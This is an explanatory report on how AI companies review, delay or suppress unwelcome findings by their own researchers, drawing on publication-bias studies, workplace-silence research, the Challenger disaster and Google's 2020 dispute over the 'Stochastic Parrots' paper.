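# How AI Companies Handle Unwelcome Findings from Their Own Researchers

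## How a research finding gets from a company's researchers to the public

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ researchers who look for flaws in AI models, measure how people use them and write papers about the results, often for the same conferences as university scientists. Sometimes these researchers find things their employer would rather not hear, such as that a product harms some of its users or that a celebrated paper contains an error. In this report, an unwelcome finding is one that could damage the company's products, reputation, legal position or policy aims if the company acted on it or the public learned of it.

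These findings matter more than ordinary office disagreements because often nobody else could make them. Outsiders can question a chatbot, but they cannot read what millions of people asked it last week, test unreleased versions, or change the product for half its users and compare the two halves. According to Saunders's newsletter essay *AI Politics 13*, for example, legislators in several American states passed laws on who pays for the electricity that data centres use, working from utility filings and industry claims partly because the companies keep their own figures internal.

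Most of what the public knows about how AI companies handle unwelcome findings comes from leaks, lawsuits and former employees. This evidence is a skewed sample, and the companies dispute much of it.

### From question to release

A finding reaches the public through roughly eight steps: the choice of question, access to data and computing power, the internal write-up, a manager's approval, publication review, legal review, communications review and release. The order varies, and one person may control several steps.

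Researchers usually propose a question, and a manager agrees to let them spend time on it. According to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), Google began in June 2020 to require researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, as described on internal webpages. These subjects included bias in Google's own services, face analysis, the oil industry, China and systems that recommend content. If a question is dropped at this stage, there is no draft, data or result to leak later.

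In spring 2026 the *New York Times* reported, citing anonymous sources, that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had stopped or sidelined studies on five subjects, including the environmental impact of AI and how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions. In Saunders's account of the report, Lehane described a preference about method: "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." OpenAI had already denied suppressing research when an earlier departure raised the issue. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes a spokesman's statement from that time that the company had expanded its economic research.

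To pursue a question, the researcher next needs data and chips. The teams that run the product control the usage logs, and executives divide up the computing power. The product teams can limit a study by granting a smaller sample, and executives can delay it by putting it at the back of the queue, without either group forbidding it. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, spoke of having to balance "serving" (running models for customers) with training new ones. A study of harms competes with both for computing power and brings in no revenue.

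Researchers can also lose access to information when their team is moved. In August 2026 Google decided to move DeepMind's AI responsibility unit, about 90 people who study matters such as the psychological effects of chatbots, into its lobbying and public policy arm. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about the work of the teams building Gemini, Google's flagship model, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. These are fears about the effects of a reorganisation, not documented cases of researchers being refused data.

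Researchers next write up the result for colleagues, and managers may tell them which words to avoid. Woo reports in *Google Strips DEI Language From Some Internal Research Studies*, citing a person with direct knowledge of the instruction, that Google employees told staff who did user research on the company's devices to remove language about diversity, equity and inclusion or lock down access to their documents. This work was not written for outside publication, but restricting an internal document still matters because the engineers who could fix a problem may never read about it.

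A manager then decides whether the work goes further, and can stop it by leaving it unreviewed, so it matters a lot whom the researchers report to. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Lehane, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*, citing *WIRED*. Lehane is also responsible for the company's standing with governments. This doesn't prove anything about a particular study, but it means that researchers have to bring unwelcome findings to someone with a professional interest in favorable ones.

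Publication review is the internal approval a paper needs before its authors may submit or post it. Senior researchers usually carry it out, and Google's standard review covers problems such as disclosed trade secrets. Reviewers can refuse a paper, ask for changes or delay publication. An embargo is a fixed delay between finishing a paper and being free to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. Six people told *The Information* that Meta's long-standing AI research laboratory, FAIR, also had to pass a stricter review before releasing its projects, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly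 clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

In legal review, company lawyers read the research and may ask the researchers to change it, limit data collection or keep the work secret. A Google paper from December 2020 reported that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft explained that such disclosures could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After the company's reviews, the researchers removed the legal risks, which a regulator or a claimant's lawyer would have turned to first, and Google published the paper with the technical result intact.

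Communications reviewers check the same text for its effect on the company's image and lobbying. They may have no power to reject a paper, but they can propose wording, as can managers with the same concerns. In summer 2020, a senior Google manager told researchers studying recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not hide from the real challenges. The researchers removed every reference to Google products. Their draft had raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version said instead that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content." It also did not credit any Google researchers, and Reuters could not determine why.

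Executives and press officers decide when and where to release a paper, and whether to draw attention to it with a blog post. They also have some influence over researchers who want to speak without approval. DeepMind's contracts forbade staff to criticise the company even after leaving, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on a November 2026 report in the *Washington Post*. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff. It had begun to drop the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones.

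### Acting on a finding and publishing it

Whether a company acts on a finding and whether it publishes it are separate questions, though people arguing about suppression often treat them as one. Suppose a team discovers that its company's chatbot encourages teenagers who ask about crash diets. The company could act on the finding and publish it, act without publishing, publish without acting, or do neither.

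- The company retrains the chatbot and publishes the study. Users get a safer product, and rivals learn to look for the same fault.
- The company retrains the chatbot and publishes nothing. Its own users are safer, but parents never learn what the old version told their children, and other companies' chatbots carry on as before. Real cases of this sort rarely surface, presumably because a researcher whose work led to a fix has little reason to leak it.
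- The company publishes and changes nothing. It can be hard to tell from outside whether this has happened. Anthropic released experiments in which junior engineers who used its programming tool, Claude Code, finished their tasks not much faster and understood the work less when quizzed afterwards, as Saunders notes. Publication alone does not reveal whether Claude Code changed as a result.
- The company does neither. The write-up goes into a restricted folder and the chatbot goes on giving the same advice.

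A company absorbs a finding when it changes its practice because of the finding, publishes it, or both. It rejects a finding when it stops, alters, delays or ignores it for reasons other than the finding's quality. A company can do both with the same finding, for example by fixing the product but suppressing the paper. People inside and outside the company will then give very different but accurate accounts of what happened.

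### Good reasons for review, and a test for bad ones

Companies need to review findings before publishing them because immediate release can cause harm. A paper that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards is a security risk until those safeguards are fixed. Publication can also violate people's privacy, so the Google researchers who extracted personal data from a language model could not responsibly have published all of it.

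Protecting trade secrets is also a fair reason to hold back research, though it can be stretched to cover a lot. DeepMind wanted its embargo to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a similar reason when they sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). A company may also fairly hold back research that is weak or premature. Saunders, a critic of OpenAI's choices, concedes that reasonable researchers can disagree about whether anyone should attempt long-run economic forecasts for a three-year-old technology.

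Margaret Mitchell, then a senior scientist at Google, told Reuters in 2020 that if researchers could not publish "on grounds that are not in line with high-quality peer review", this was becoming a serious problem of censorship. Taken literally, her standard would not let a company block a paper to protect trade secrets, and no company will accept that. Accepting whatever reason the company gives is no better, because almost any paper about a commercial AI system involves something confidential and could be blocked on that ground.

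A useful test of a company's review process is whether it holds papers that embarrass the company to a stricter standard than papers that flatter it. Other institutions that handle confidential information have adopted rules similar to this test. The *Requirements and Policies Manual* of Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory that handles export-controlled information, lets divisions add their own publication reviews if the extra review is "fair and unbiased" and does not unfairly constrain scientific inquiry.

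The test sorts some of the cases above quite well. The *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind's rules made it harder to publish papers that would reveal commercially valuable techniques or could expose weaknesses in products. Holding back a valuable technique passes the test, because that paper would have made DeepMind look good, but holding back a weakness fails unless an attacker could also use it. Google's list of sensitive topics appears neutral, because a study that cleared Google's services of bias would face the same extra review as one that found bias. The reviewers' requests may still favor good news, since a manager seems unlikely to ask researchers to make a positive paper sound more worried.

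More often, outsiders don't have the evidence to apply the test. OpenAI's economists shared a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Outsiders would need to see the drafts that weren't released to know whether the company would have published a finding of 40 minutes lost, based on the same data and methods.

### What selective release does to the record

Medicine has had this problem longer and has measured it. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' habit of publishing positive results much more readily than negative ones. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes his worst case, in which the journals fill with the 5 percent of studies that found an effect by chance.

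Rosenthal later worked with Turner, Matthews and colleagues on *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, had reviewed 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The team obtained those reviews, searched for a journal article matching each trial, and wrote to the manufacturers when it could not find one.

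| | FDA judged the trial positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article presented it as positive | 37 | 11 | 48 |
| Article presented it as not positive | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No article found | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| All trials | 38 | 36 | 74 |

The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. A doctor who read all the published articles would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51 (94%).

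Missing trials and favourable presentation each produced part of the gap, and the table makes it possible to separate them. If the same 23 trials had gone unpublished but every published article had agreed with the FDA, readers would have seen 37 positive trials out of 51, or 73%. Missing trials therefore account for the rise from 51% to 73%, and favourable presentation in 11 articles accounts for the rise from 73% to 94%. In those 11 articles, the result that the researchers had committed in advance to measuring was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left it out, and two put it behind a more flattering result. Softening the findings distorted the published record about as much as withholding trials did, so the fact that a company published a paper does not show that it reported the finding accurately.

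The distortion inflated estimates of how well the drugs work. The drugs beat placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third more.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the manufacturers had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. They also counted a trial as missing if it had appeared only in an article that pooled several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found only nine that had never appeared anywhere. But just 22% of the trials that appeared solely in pooled articles had their own result on the original question reported.

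Reporting has improved since. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis on 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals published articles that agreed with the FDA for all 15 positive trials and for 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, the share was 11% among trials that were not positive.

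Nobody can yet make this calculation for an AI company because it requires a complete list of studies, including the unsuccessful ones. Turner's team had such a list because drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application. The companies must also fix their methods beforehand and submit the raw data, so that the FDA's statisticians can judge each trial themselves. Medicine has since extended registration to counter selective reporting. AI companies file no such list of their internal research, and no independent body examines the data behind it. Researchers also have no agreed way to score the results, since a study of who uses ChatGPT has no equivalent to testing a drug against a placebo.

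The companies instead report how many papers they published. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said in December 2020 that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That figure corresponds to the 51 published studies in Turner's table, but there is no figure corresponding to the 74, which includes the unpublished studies. The total can't be worked out from leaks either, because they come mostly from the disputes that went badly. Counting them would make the companies look worse than a full list might, just as counting only published papers may make them look better.

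## Why employees hold back bad news and managers fail to hear it

A complete list of an AI company's studies would still leave out anything its researchers noticed and decided not to mention. A finding can be lost without any reviewer blocking it, because a researcher who sees something troubling in the usage logs can drop the question, or raise it so gently that her manager doesn't realise it is serious.

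Management scholars have studied this behaviour for decades, mostly in restaurants, hospitals and offices. They use *voice* to mean speaking up at work with concerns or suggestions, and *organizational silence* to mean that employees widely withhold concerns because they think speaking up is useless or dangerous.

### A model of organizational silence

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) try to explain why most people in an organisation might keep quiet about the same problem, starting with the managers. Most people dislike criticism, and managers may feel a particularly strong need to avoid looking incompetent. They also tend to see criticism from subordinates as less accurate, and more of a threat to their authority, than criticism from their own bosses. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument by the same authors, adds three beliefs that managers often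 hold without saying so: that employees are self-interested and can't be trusted, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

Managers who think this way make decisions centrally, rarely survey their staff and give them few ways to raise complaints. If an employee objects to a planned change, they assume she feels threatened by it or hasn't understood it. When they do want an opinion, they ask someone who probably shares theirs.

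Employees then work out together what all this means. If a colleague criticises a policy and soon afterwards misses a promotion, they may tell each other that the criticism was the reason, even if it wasn't. Staff can come to believe, more strongly than the facts justify, that speaking up is dangerous or that managers will ignore them. Morrison and Milliken expect such beliefs to form most easily among people who resemble each other and have to coordinate their work, a description that fits research teams at AI companies fairly well. Hundreds of colleagues could learn from a single well-known dispute over a paper to avoid its subject.

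In the last step, executives lose information. They hear few objections and take this for agreement, so mistakes last longer and may grow. Employees who feel shut out also become less committed, which their managers see as proof that their distrust was justified.

This theory's starting point is open to dispute. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes more recent research in which managers avoided asking for ideas because they had no authority to act on them and faced short-term targets, rather than because they felt threatened. Confident managers often asked for less feedback than insecure ones, which would be surprising if fear were the main cause. The head of a research team at an AI company may want to know whether the chatbot harms some users but have no power over the people who build it. Asking would only raise expectations she can't meet. If that is the usual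 problem, replacing defensive managers would achieve little compared with giving research managers some say over the product.

### What employees withhold, and the rules they follow

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%) and about problems with how the organisation worked (35%). Ethical or fairness issues came up in 20% of the interviews. One man at a non-profit said he and his colleagues usually didn't tell project directors about gaps in the research.

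Four fears or doubts came up about equally often when the interviewees explained their silence:

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| They would damage relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
| Speaking would make no difference | 25% |
| They would lose their job or a promotion, or suffer other punishment | 22.5% |

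In a sample this small, 30% is 12 people and 22.5% is nine, so the order means little. All 40 were also part-time business students who had volunteered and were offered entry in a raffle for a restaurant voucher. But *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* (Detert, Burris and Harrison, 2010) reported similar results from a larger survey of 439 full-time employees. About a quarter kept quiet because they thought speaking up was a waste of time, and about a fifth because they feared the consequences. Three later studies, described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*, also linked silence to a sense of powerlessness.

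A law against firing people who speak up would therefore not address several of these reasons. Milliken and her co-authors suggest how a reputation as a troublemaker can ruin an employee's career even if nobody decides to punish her. Colleagues stop inviting the employee to discussions and stop helping with her projects. Her work suffers, and eventually she gets a poor review that her manager can honestly defend. AI researchers seem especially exposed to this because they depend on other teams for data and computing power.

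Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and felt just as uncomfortable raising it.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the unspoken rules behind this behaviour. They began with interviews in a large corporation and checked in a survey whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. In two further studies they built questionnaires to measure five of the rules, and found that the answers helped to predict silence beyond what existing explanations could. Leaderonomics' *Self-Censorship* sets the rules out for a general audience. In plain words, they are:

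- If you criticise a process, the boss who identifies with it will take it personally.
- Don't raise a problem until you have solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass your boss.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

The researchers in the first study interviewed more than 230 staff at all levels of a multinational technology company. Edmondson recounts in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that these people held back ideas for improvement as well as bad news. It is hard to see why anyone would punish a good idea, so this suggests that people follow the rules out of habit. Detert writes for the UVA Batten School that such beliefs lead people to censor themselves even where speaking might be safe.

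The rule about solid data can keep an unwelcome finding from being investigated, even though it sounds like good scientific practice. The first sign that a chatbot harms some users is likely to be a handful of odd conversations. To find out whether they are typical, a researcher needs a large sample of usage logs, which the product team controls. If she can't ask for the sample until she has solid evidence, she can't investigate further. OpenAI's leaders reportedly have a similar preference for problems that come with solutions. Demanding a solution is worse, because the person who can measure a real harm often has no idea how to fix it.

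### How managers rate people who challenge them

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) tested whether employees' fears about speaking up are justified. It separated challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, from supportive voice, which defends one. The Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* gives the details of the paper's three studies.

The first study used data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. Managers who voiced more challenges tended to get lower performance ratings, while those who voiced more support tended to get higher ones. This alone proves little, since people who are bad at their jobs may also complain more. In the second study, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager and read material in which an employee either challenged or supported a policy. They rated the challenger as less loyal,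 more threatening and a worse performer, and were less willing to adopt her ideas. The employee was fictional, so real differences in ability can't explain the result. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned the supply of a small bookstore chain's new music department. Team leaders again gave lower ratings to members who challenged them, and endorsed those members' suggestions less.

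Burris et al. (2022) acknowledge that other research has found that people who speak up get better ratings. The results probably conflict because older questionnaires counted all kinds of speaking up together, so popular suggestions could hide the penalty for unpopular ones. Unwelcome findings are mostly unpopular. A researcher who reports that a company's safeguards work is supporting its policy, while one who reports that they fail is challenging it, even if both used the same methods with equal care. If managers at AI companies behave like Burris's participants, they will see the researcher who reports failure as less competent. They would then be holding embarrassing work to a stricter standard while sincerely believing that they were judging its quality.

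Even in a company full of outspoken people, employees may withhold a lot. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled earlier research and found a correlation of only -0.15 between how much people speak up and how much they withhold, which means that each accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. On any single issue a person either speaks up or doesn't, but over a year she can do plenty of both. An AI researcher might complain every week about the shortage of chips and never mention that the chatbot gives teenagers bad advice.

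The two behaviours also have different causes. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the same paper, says the pooled data came from 162 papers. Of the explained variation in voice, 67% came from people's sense that speaking would change something and 28% from psychological safety, the belief that one can take a risk at work without punishment. For silence, the figures were 11% and 85%. A six-month study that questioned people repeatedly found the same pattern and no sign that speaking up or keeping quiet changed those beliefs.

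So a company that protects dissenters, for instance with a formal dissent procedure, can expect less silence, but it may not hear many more concerns until staff see someone act on one. And a company that eagerly adopts its researchers' suggestions may still never hear about the subjects they are afraid to raise.

### Challenger and the warnings that became routine

Sometimes employees do report the problem, repeatedly and in writing, and the organisation still doesn't act. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

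In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced what people at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, had known about the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings, although the design allowed for no erosion. Engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and noted that the second ring would act as a backup. They classified the damage as an acceptable risk and explained why in NASA's formal reviews. Damage within the expected range on later flights seemed to confirm their analysis. When the damage was worse than expected, the engineers analysed it again and accepted a little more.

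Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. The damage appeared in the review documents with a technical justification, and senior officials who read condensed summaries of many such problems had little reason to examine this one more closely.

The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings would be at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected that the data didn't show cold was the cause, since gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

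The engineers were right, but the discussion had compared only flights with damaged rings. Including the undamaged flights would have made their case. A presidential commission later compared all the flights and found that rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights below 66°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

In Vaughan's view, the NASA managers were applying their usual standard, which gave more weight to numbers than to an engineer's judgement. If so, an organisation can reject a warning even when everyone follows procedure and nobody means to hide anything. The procedure was still lopsided, because the managers wanted proof that cold was dangerous even though nobody had shown that the rings would seal in freezing weather.

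The same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a company decides to tolerate harmful advice in 1% of conversations about dieting. The next version reaches 1.2%, and the team finds most of the extra cases are mild and raises the limit. A few versions later the limit is 2%, and the team has carefully documented its reasons for each increase. A researcher who objects at that point is asking her colleagues to reopen several decisions they have already reviewed, and probably to delay a release.

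The main criticism of Vaughan is that she excuses the managers too readily. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, against the views of their own engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had to prove beyond doubt at the meeting that the launch was unsafe, when a contractor would normally have to show that it was safe. Vaughan replied that harsh questioning was routine in NASA's reviews and that the managers believed they were doing their jobs. Her account seems much stronger for the five years of gradual acceptance than for the final night, when several people made an identifiable choice under pressure to launch. Gradual acceptance and deliberate choice can both occur at one company, and managers who want to ignore bad news can use routines that nobody designed to hide it.

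### Leaving instead of speaking

An employee who can't get a hearing can also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), argued that when an organisation gets worse, people can either leave it, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people put off leaving and gives voice more time to work.

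Exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) affect each other. If leaving is easy, people have less reason to complain, and those who care most about the problem may leave first, depriving the organisation of its best critics. If leaving is impossible, people can't back their complaints with a threat to leave. Voice should therefore work best when people could leave but would rather stay.

Leading AI researchers can usually find another job quickly. If nothing else mattered, we would expect many to leave and few to speak up. But many also hold company shares, which typically vest (become the employee's to keep) over several years, and they would lose the unvested shares by leaving too early. That keeps researchers in place, but they still may not speak up, since doing so may get them dismissed.

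Suppose a researcher holds $2 million in shares, half of them unvested. If her paper knocked 0.1% off the company's value, she would lose $2,000. If the paper got her dismissed, she would lose the unvested $1 million, so even a 1% chance of dismissal means an expected loss of $10,000. Her stake in the share price matters much less here than her need to stay on good terms with the company until her shares vest. Hirschman's argument therefore implies that researchers in her position will tend to keep quiet until their shares vest, then leave, and criticise the company only afterwards, if at all. But some researchers join an AI company because they believe in its mission, and out of loyalty they may keep pressing a concern internally long after someone motivated mainly by money would have left.

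A company can also make it expensive for employees to criticize it after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, he risked about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Even an unenforced threat can deter people who don't know that the company won't enforce it. The same goes for DeepMind's clause against criticism by former staff, which Google says it does not plan to enforce.

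Kokotajlo's case shows that someone will give up a lot of money to speak, but not how many others signed and kept quiet. That number would be a much better test of Hirschman's prediction.

### Evidence from technology workers

Almost all of this research relies on people outside AI describing their own behaviour. Surveys can measure how often people remember withholding a concern, but they can't show whether the concern was correct, whether managers would have acted on it, or whether a particular researcher at Google or Meta kept a finding to herself. Compared with restaurant managers, AI researchers have rare skills and a tradition of open publication, which should make it easier to speak up, but they also have far more money at stake, which could make it harder.

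*Speaking up, falling silent* (Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck, 2026) is a six-year study of a newly founded technology company that encouraged candour and let staff manage themselves. Some occupational groups, divided largely by gender, still spoke much more than others, and people came to share beliefs about whose knowledge counted. The study covers only one company, which was not an AI laboratory, but an AI company with a seemingly open culture could have the same problem. It might listen to its computer scientists on every subject but not to the psychologists who study its users.

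Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 people who work on software at more than 100 companies. They concluded that practitioners often lack the support they need to deal with ethical problems. Women, disabled people and members of ethnic minorities reported such problems more often and also felt more able to do something about them, the opposite of what one would expect if this depended only on power. The researchers recruited through a website that pays people to answer surveys, and only 14% of respondents were data scientists, so the results may not apply to senior staff at a leading AI company.

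*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports emotional and moral fatigue among AI practitioners who keep raising concerns about fairness, particularly when they feel alone in doing so. Sherf and his co-authors had earlier found that burnout is much more strongly associated with silence than with speaking up. The two results are compatible, because someone who repeatedly raises one problem has probably also learned to keep quiet about others.

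*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines people who went further and reported wrongdoing. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40% to 80% of the cases. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career prospects in 43% to 57% of them, and four of the 30 people received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously. Everyone in the study spoke up, so the figures don't measure how many others stayed quiet because of the same fears. Cases that end badly may also be easier to find, so the sample may overstate the harm.

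Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers, signed a letter in July 2026 as worries grew about the dangers of advanced AI, which is evidence that AI workers are not generally silent. But *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. A press report of one study is weak evidence, but the two reports need not conflict, because signing a letter about the whole industry with 1,300 others is much safer than telling your own manager in a meeting that the product your team is about to release has a serious fault.

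A survey by AIWI and Coventry University asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops them from speaking up. AIWI has promised to publish a report. The survey is anonymous and does not compare companies. Participation is voluntary, so those who most fear being identified may be the least likely to take part.

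## Google's review of research papers: the 2020 language-model dispute and the rules since

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru at the end of 2020 is probably the best-documented case of an AI company trying to stop a paper by its own researchers. Within a week, both sides' emails were public, a co-author had given the draft to a journalist, and Google employees had published their own account of the review. Outsiders can therefore check Google's reasons against evidence that Google didn't select, which is unusual in such disputes.

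Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team of about 12 people with Margaret Mitchell. She was known for a 2018 study that found facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers, and often criticised Google's record on hiring and promoting women and minorities.

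### What the paper argued

Gebru and Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with several colleagues. The "parrots" are large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The paper describes these models as stringing words together by probability without understanding them, a description that many researchers would now dispute. Bender gave a draft to MIT Technology Review, which summarised the argument in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

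"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" objected to the energy that large models consume. It cited a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues that estimated the emissions from neural architecture search, a technique in which a computer tries out many designs for a model. Training one language model this way would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars over their lifetimes. Training a version of BERT, Google's language model, emitted about 0.65 tonnes, nearly as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. The paper argued that wealthy organisations get most of the benefit from such models, while climate change does most harm to marginalised communities.

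They also worried about the training text. Developers collect so much of it from the internet that nobody can check it, so racist and sexist language gets in. People with little internet access write little of it, so the models reproduce the habits of the richest countries. A model trained on older text will also miss changes in how people talk, such as those the MeToo movement tried to bring about. The authors considered a dataset "inherently risky" if it was too large to document.

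"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that because companies could make money from systems that imitate language well, researchers put less effort into systems that might understand it or learn from smaller, carefully chosen datasets. It also warned that people trust fluent text even when it is wrong. In 2017, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and police arrested him.

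Hardly any of this was new. The authors reviewed other people's research, citing 128 sources, and nothing in the summary depended on Google's private data, so a university team could have written the same paper. But Google had invented the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and used BERT in its search engine. Criticism of a company's main line of research is more embarrassing when it comes from the company's own ethics experts than when it comes from outsiders.

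### From approval to the order to withdraw

Gebru said she told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and over the next two months heard from them only when they wanted updates. She sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had chosen some who built language models, some who used them, some who studied their biases and some who were likely to disagree with her.

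Sources differ on when Google approved the paper. According to VentureBeat (2020), an open letter from a staff group called Google Walkout for Real Change said that a subject expert and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, approved it in September. Vice reports that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day. Perhaps Bengio and the expert agreed informally before the paper entered Google's approval system. Either way, the authors had permission when they sent it to a computer science conference planned for the following March.

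On Thursday 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research and Bengio's superior, called Gebru to a meeting at about two and a half hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru asked what was wrong with it and who had objected. She was eventually told that her manager could read her the feedback from a "privileged and confidential" document, but that she could not know who had written it. The label is unusual for comments on a literature review, because companies normally use "privileged" for communications with their lawyers that they want to be able to keep out of court.

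Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response to whatever criticisms she could piece together. She sent it on 27 November and asked for "further conversation rather than just further orders". On 30 November, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or taken the authors' names off it.

Gebru then set conditions for staying at Google, and that week she emailed an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI research group and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints the message in full. Most of it concerns diversity. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody held the company's leaders accountable, and suggested looking for ways to put outside pressure on Google, for instance through members of Congress. She described the treatment of her paper as an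 example of "silencing".

On 2 December 2020, Google cut off Timnit Gebru's corporate account. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, emailed staff an explanation the next morning.

### Late notice and missing literature

Dean said Google rejected the paper because its authors had shared it only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had ignored too much relevant research.

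He seems to have been right about the day's notice, since it matches the dates in Vice. But staff disputed that the two-week rule was real. According to the open letter, data from the review system showed that researchers submitted nearly half of all papers with a day's notice or less. If so, Google was enforcing a rule against Gebru that it usually ignored. The short notice also can't explain much by itself, because six weeks passed between the approval on 8 October and the meeting on 19 November, three times as long as the reviewers were supposed to need.

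Dean said the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work on making them much more efficient, and raised concerns about bias without considering recent attempts to reduce it. MIT Technology Review found that the draft did mention several efforts to shrink models, cut their computing costs and measure their biases, but its authors argued that these were not enough. Bender said she was "very open" to adding references.

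Later evidence supports Dean on one point. In April 2021, David Patterson, Dean and colleagues published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. They calculated that the architecture search in Strubell's example had emitted about 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 1/88 of what Strubell's team had estimated from outside the company. The most striking number that Gebru and her co-authors cited was therefore far too high. They could not have known this from the published literature, because Google had the correct figures but had not yet released them. A reviewer could have improved their paper by offering them the data.

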